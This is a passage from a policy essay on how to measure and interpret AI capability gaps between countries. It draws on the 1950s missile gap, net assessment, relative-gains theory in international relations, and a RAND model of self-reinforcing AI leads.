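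Fearon doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. The leading country would need to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. A first strike would involve thousands of steps that no one could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks, choose its moves at random or smuggle weapons in. Fearon concedes that better AI could weaken existing nuclear forces and lead to a costly effort to rebuild them. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly feared that its rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

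Sufficiency supports reporting absolute results when a certain level of ability is enough to cause harm and a rival's greater ability can't offset it. Help with biological weapons largely meets these conditions. Cyberattacks often don't meet them, because a defender with a better model may find and fix the vulnerabilities first.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. US intelligence estimates changed over time.

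| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
| --- | --- |
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ready to launch by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in operation |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in operation |
| Later count for 1961 | About 4 |

The US by then had several dozen ICBMs, so there was a large gap in its own favour.

The early figures were projections of what Soviet factories could build. Analysts had little evidence of what the factories were actually building, because they had few photographs of possible missile sites until US spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. The armed services also disagreed in ways that suited their budgets. In June 1961, the Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, thought the official estimate was too low, while the Army and Navy thought it was too high.

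The correction didn't undo the effects of the mistake. The US went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for his country's real inferiority.

AI evaluators can test a released model directly, unlike the analysts who projected Soviet missile numbers in 1958. The evaluators' estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ranged from two to eight months, whereas the 1958 projection was more than 100 times too high. Outsiders assessing unreleased models are closer to the position of the 1958 analysts. They may know roughly how many chips a developer has, but they have to forecast rather than observe what it could train with them, as the analysts did with what Soviet factories could build.

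Kreps thinks this kind of ambiguity is the main danger in the AI race. She wants rivals to be able to see benchmark results and the scale of each other's training, and argues that a faster, more transparent race could be safer than a slow, secretive one. The missile gap supports her case for transparency, since satellite photographs ended the scare, but not her case for speed, because building missiles faster wouldn't have shown either side how many the other had. Brundage also objects that speed leads developers to cut corners on safety.

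The example of the missile gap supports publishing relative results when evaluators have observed both sides, report a range of uncertainty, and keep projections separate from those results.

### Comparing forces in a scenario

Even an accurate count of weapons may not show who would win. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and France surrendered within six weeks. Germany had concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions, and most of them attacked where the French least expected it.

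Andrew Marshall argued in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966) that a country has no single amount of military power, because its strength depends on whom it is fighting, where, and for how long. From 1973, he led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. A net assessment compares two sides in a particular situation, taking into account geography, training, supplies, tactics and how each side is likely to respond to the other.

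Peter Haigh's warning to British companies in December 2026 was a rough assessment of this kind because it considered both attackers' likely future models and the weak protection of many UK networks. For a fuller assessment, analysts would choose a particular target, such as a regional electricity company, and estimate which models attackers could get, how many attempts they could make, how quickly the company would notice an intrusion, and how long it would take to restore power. An attacker with the world's tenth-best model might do more damage to this company than an attacker with the best model could do to a well-defended bank.

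The result of a net assessment depends heavily on the scenario the analysts choose, and a government may keep the details secret, so outsiders often can't check it. The comparison supports reporting absolute results of AI evaluations in enough detail for others to use in their own scenarios. Success rates, costs, time taken and the defences present are much more useful for this than a model's rank. Relative results are useful when the scenario includes two sides with different models.

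### Do states care about gains or gaps?

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether states mainly want to be better off or to be better off than their rivals. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states worry about gaps because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction with an agreement as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it worries about the difference. Suppose two countries could share a technique for controlling AI systems that is worth 3 to one and 5 to the other. The first country's satisfaction is 3 − 2k. If k is above 1.5, it refuses, although the technique would make both countries safer.

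Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), explained when it makes sense for a state to refuse a deal that benefits it but benefits a rival more. In his model, states care only about how well off they end up. They worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could use it to attack them without suffering unacceptable losses. If war is too destructive to be worth starting, they can accept the unequal deal.

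Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the worry also weakens as the number of states grows. If a third country gets nothing from the technique, the first country falls 2 points behind its partner but moves 3 points ahead of the third. By refusing, it would avoid falling behind its partner but give up its gain on the third country.

If Fearon is right that an AI lead wouldn't make it safe to attack a nuclear power, Powell's condition gives the US and China less reason to worry about relative gains than their leaders suggest. Fearon thinks they share an interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons away from terrorists, and an absolute result about how much a model helps terrorists would be useful to both. But if AI did make attack or coercion safe, a gap of a few months could matter a great deal to the country that was behind.

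Snidal argues that relative gains matter most when only two states compete, which is a reason for evaluators to include developers from more countries than just the US and China. But those two are so far ahead of the others that adding more countries may not change much.

### A benchmark score is not a fleet

Comparisons with military power can mislead because AI knowledge, unlike a battleship, can be copied over the internet. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article in the online legal publication Lawfare, that this knowledge spreads so easily that racing ahead often helps the followers. OpenAI built its early lead on an architecture that Google had published. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its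 own reasoning model four months later.

Followers can also train their models on the answers of a leader's models, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but its figures suggest that copying can be cheap compared with building a navy.

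Arbel and Tokson also object that an AI race has no finish line. The space race could end with a landing on the Moon, whereas AI developers would keep competing after any success. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival or otherwise preventing it from developing AI. This is a good argument against treating a lead of a few months as victory, but a weaker one against measuring the lead, since a temporary advantage can still matter in a crisis. Arbel and Tokson agree that a US lead is worth having.

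Some military leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Few competitors can copy these machines because making them requires factories and practical know-how. AI depends on algorithms, which leak quickly, but also on chips, which a country still needs to run a model it has copied or stolen. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on countries that are close behind the US.

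A benchmark score also doesn't measure how much a country uses its models. Suppose one country's best model can do 90% of a certain kind of office work, but only 10% of offices use it. In another country, a weaker model can do 70% of the work, and 40% of offices use it. AI then does 9% of the work in the first country and 28% in the second, about three times the share despite the weaker model.

Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useful to an army only after people have built factories, trained units and made thousands of small decisions. He suspects that the largest military benefits may go to whichever country best uses AI to improve its arms industry. Scores on a test of programming or mathematics are therefore more like the results of a weapons trial than a count of ships. They are evidence about the models, but assessing national power also requires data on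 chips, electricity and adoption.

### When would a lead last?

Some leads reinforce themselves. If both sides in Lanchester's battle have equally effective weapons, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(b − r)/dt = k(b − r)

so the gap grows in proportion to its own size. Blue starts 500 soldiers ahead of Red and finishes 866 ahead. An AI lead would behave like this if better AI helped its owner to improve AI faster than a follower could copy the results.

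Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models two economies competing in AI. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, both on logarithmic scales. In the simplest version, after the leader's initial advantage has faded,

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

Here β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. A negative λ means a gap would shrink by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. If λx and λz are both negative, the lead fades when λx·λz is greater than β·ρ and grows when it is smaller.

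Suppose both values of λ are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10% a year, although neither gap would grow by itself. If λx is positive, AI research reinforces itself and the lead grows whatever the other values are.

The full model also includes capital and hardware, which can limit how widely a country uses AI. Sytsma simulated the model 4,000 times with different parameter values. The lead faded in about 21% of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and research was self-reinforcing in 96% of those cases.

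These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed self-reinforcing research from the start. The results are clearer when the simulations with that assumption are separated from those without it.

| | Simulations (approximate) | Lead fades | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
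| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research reinforces itself | 2,500 | None | 78% |
| Research doesn't reinforce itself | 1,500 | 56% | 5% |

Without self-reinforcing research, nearly all the extreme cases came from a leader that invested its extra income in hardware, which let it use more AI and earn more. This process is slower and easier for a follower to stop. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including tight controls on chips, that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the extreme cases without self-reinforcing research but in only 6% of those with it. Earlier action worked better in both groups.

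The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. Sytsma also leaves open whether economic dominance would bring military dominance. Fearon's argument suggests that it might not do so against a country with nuclear weapons.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and they think competitors would catch up after their own systems began to improve themselves. Even with steady exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's AI capability to the follower's would grow only if the leader's growth rate stayed higher.

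A single measurement of the gap can't show which of these is happening. Evaluators would need to repeat the comparison with the same kinds of tests. So far, they disagree about whether open-weight models are catching up. Sytsma recommends also tracking how fast countries adopt AI, how much they invest in hardware and how much wider use improves their models. Evaluators could also test self-reinforcement directly by measuring how much each new model speeds up its developer's research. A developer whose models speed up research more with each generation could turn a small lead into a lasting one, even while published rankings stay the same.
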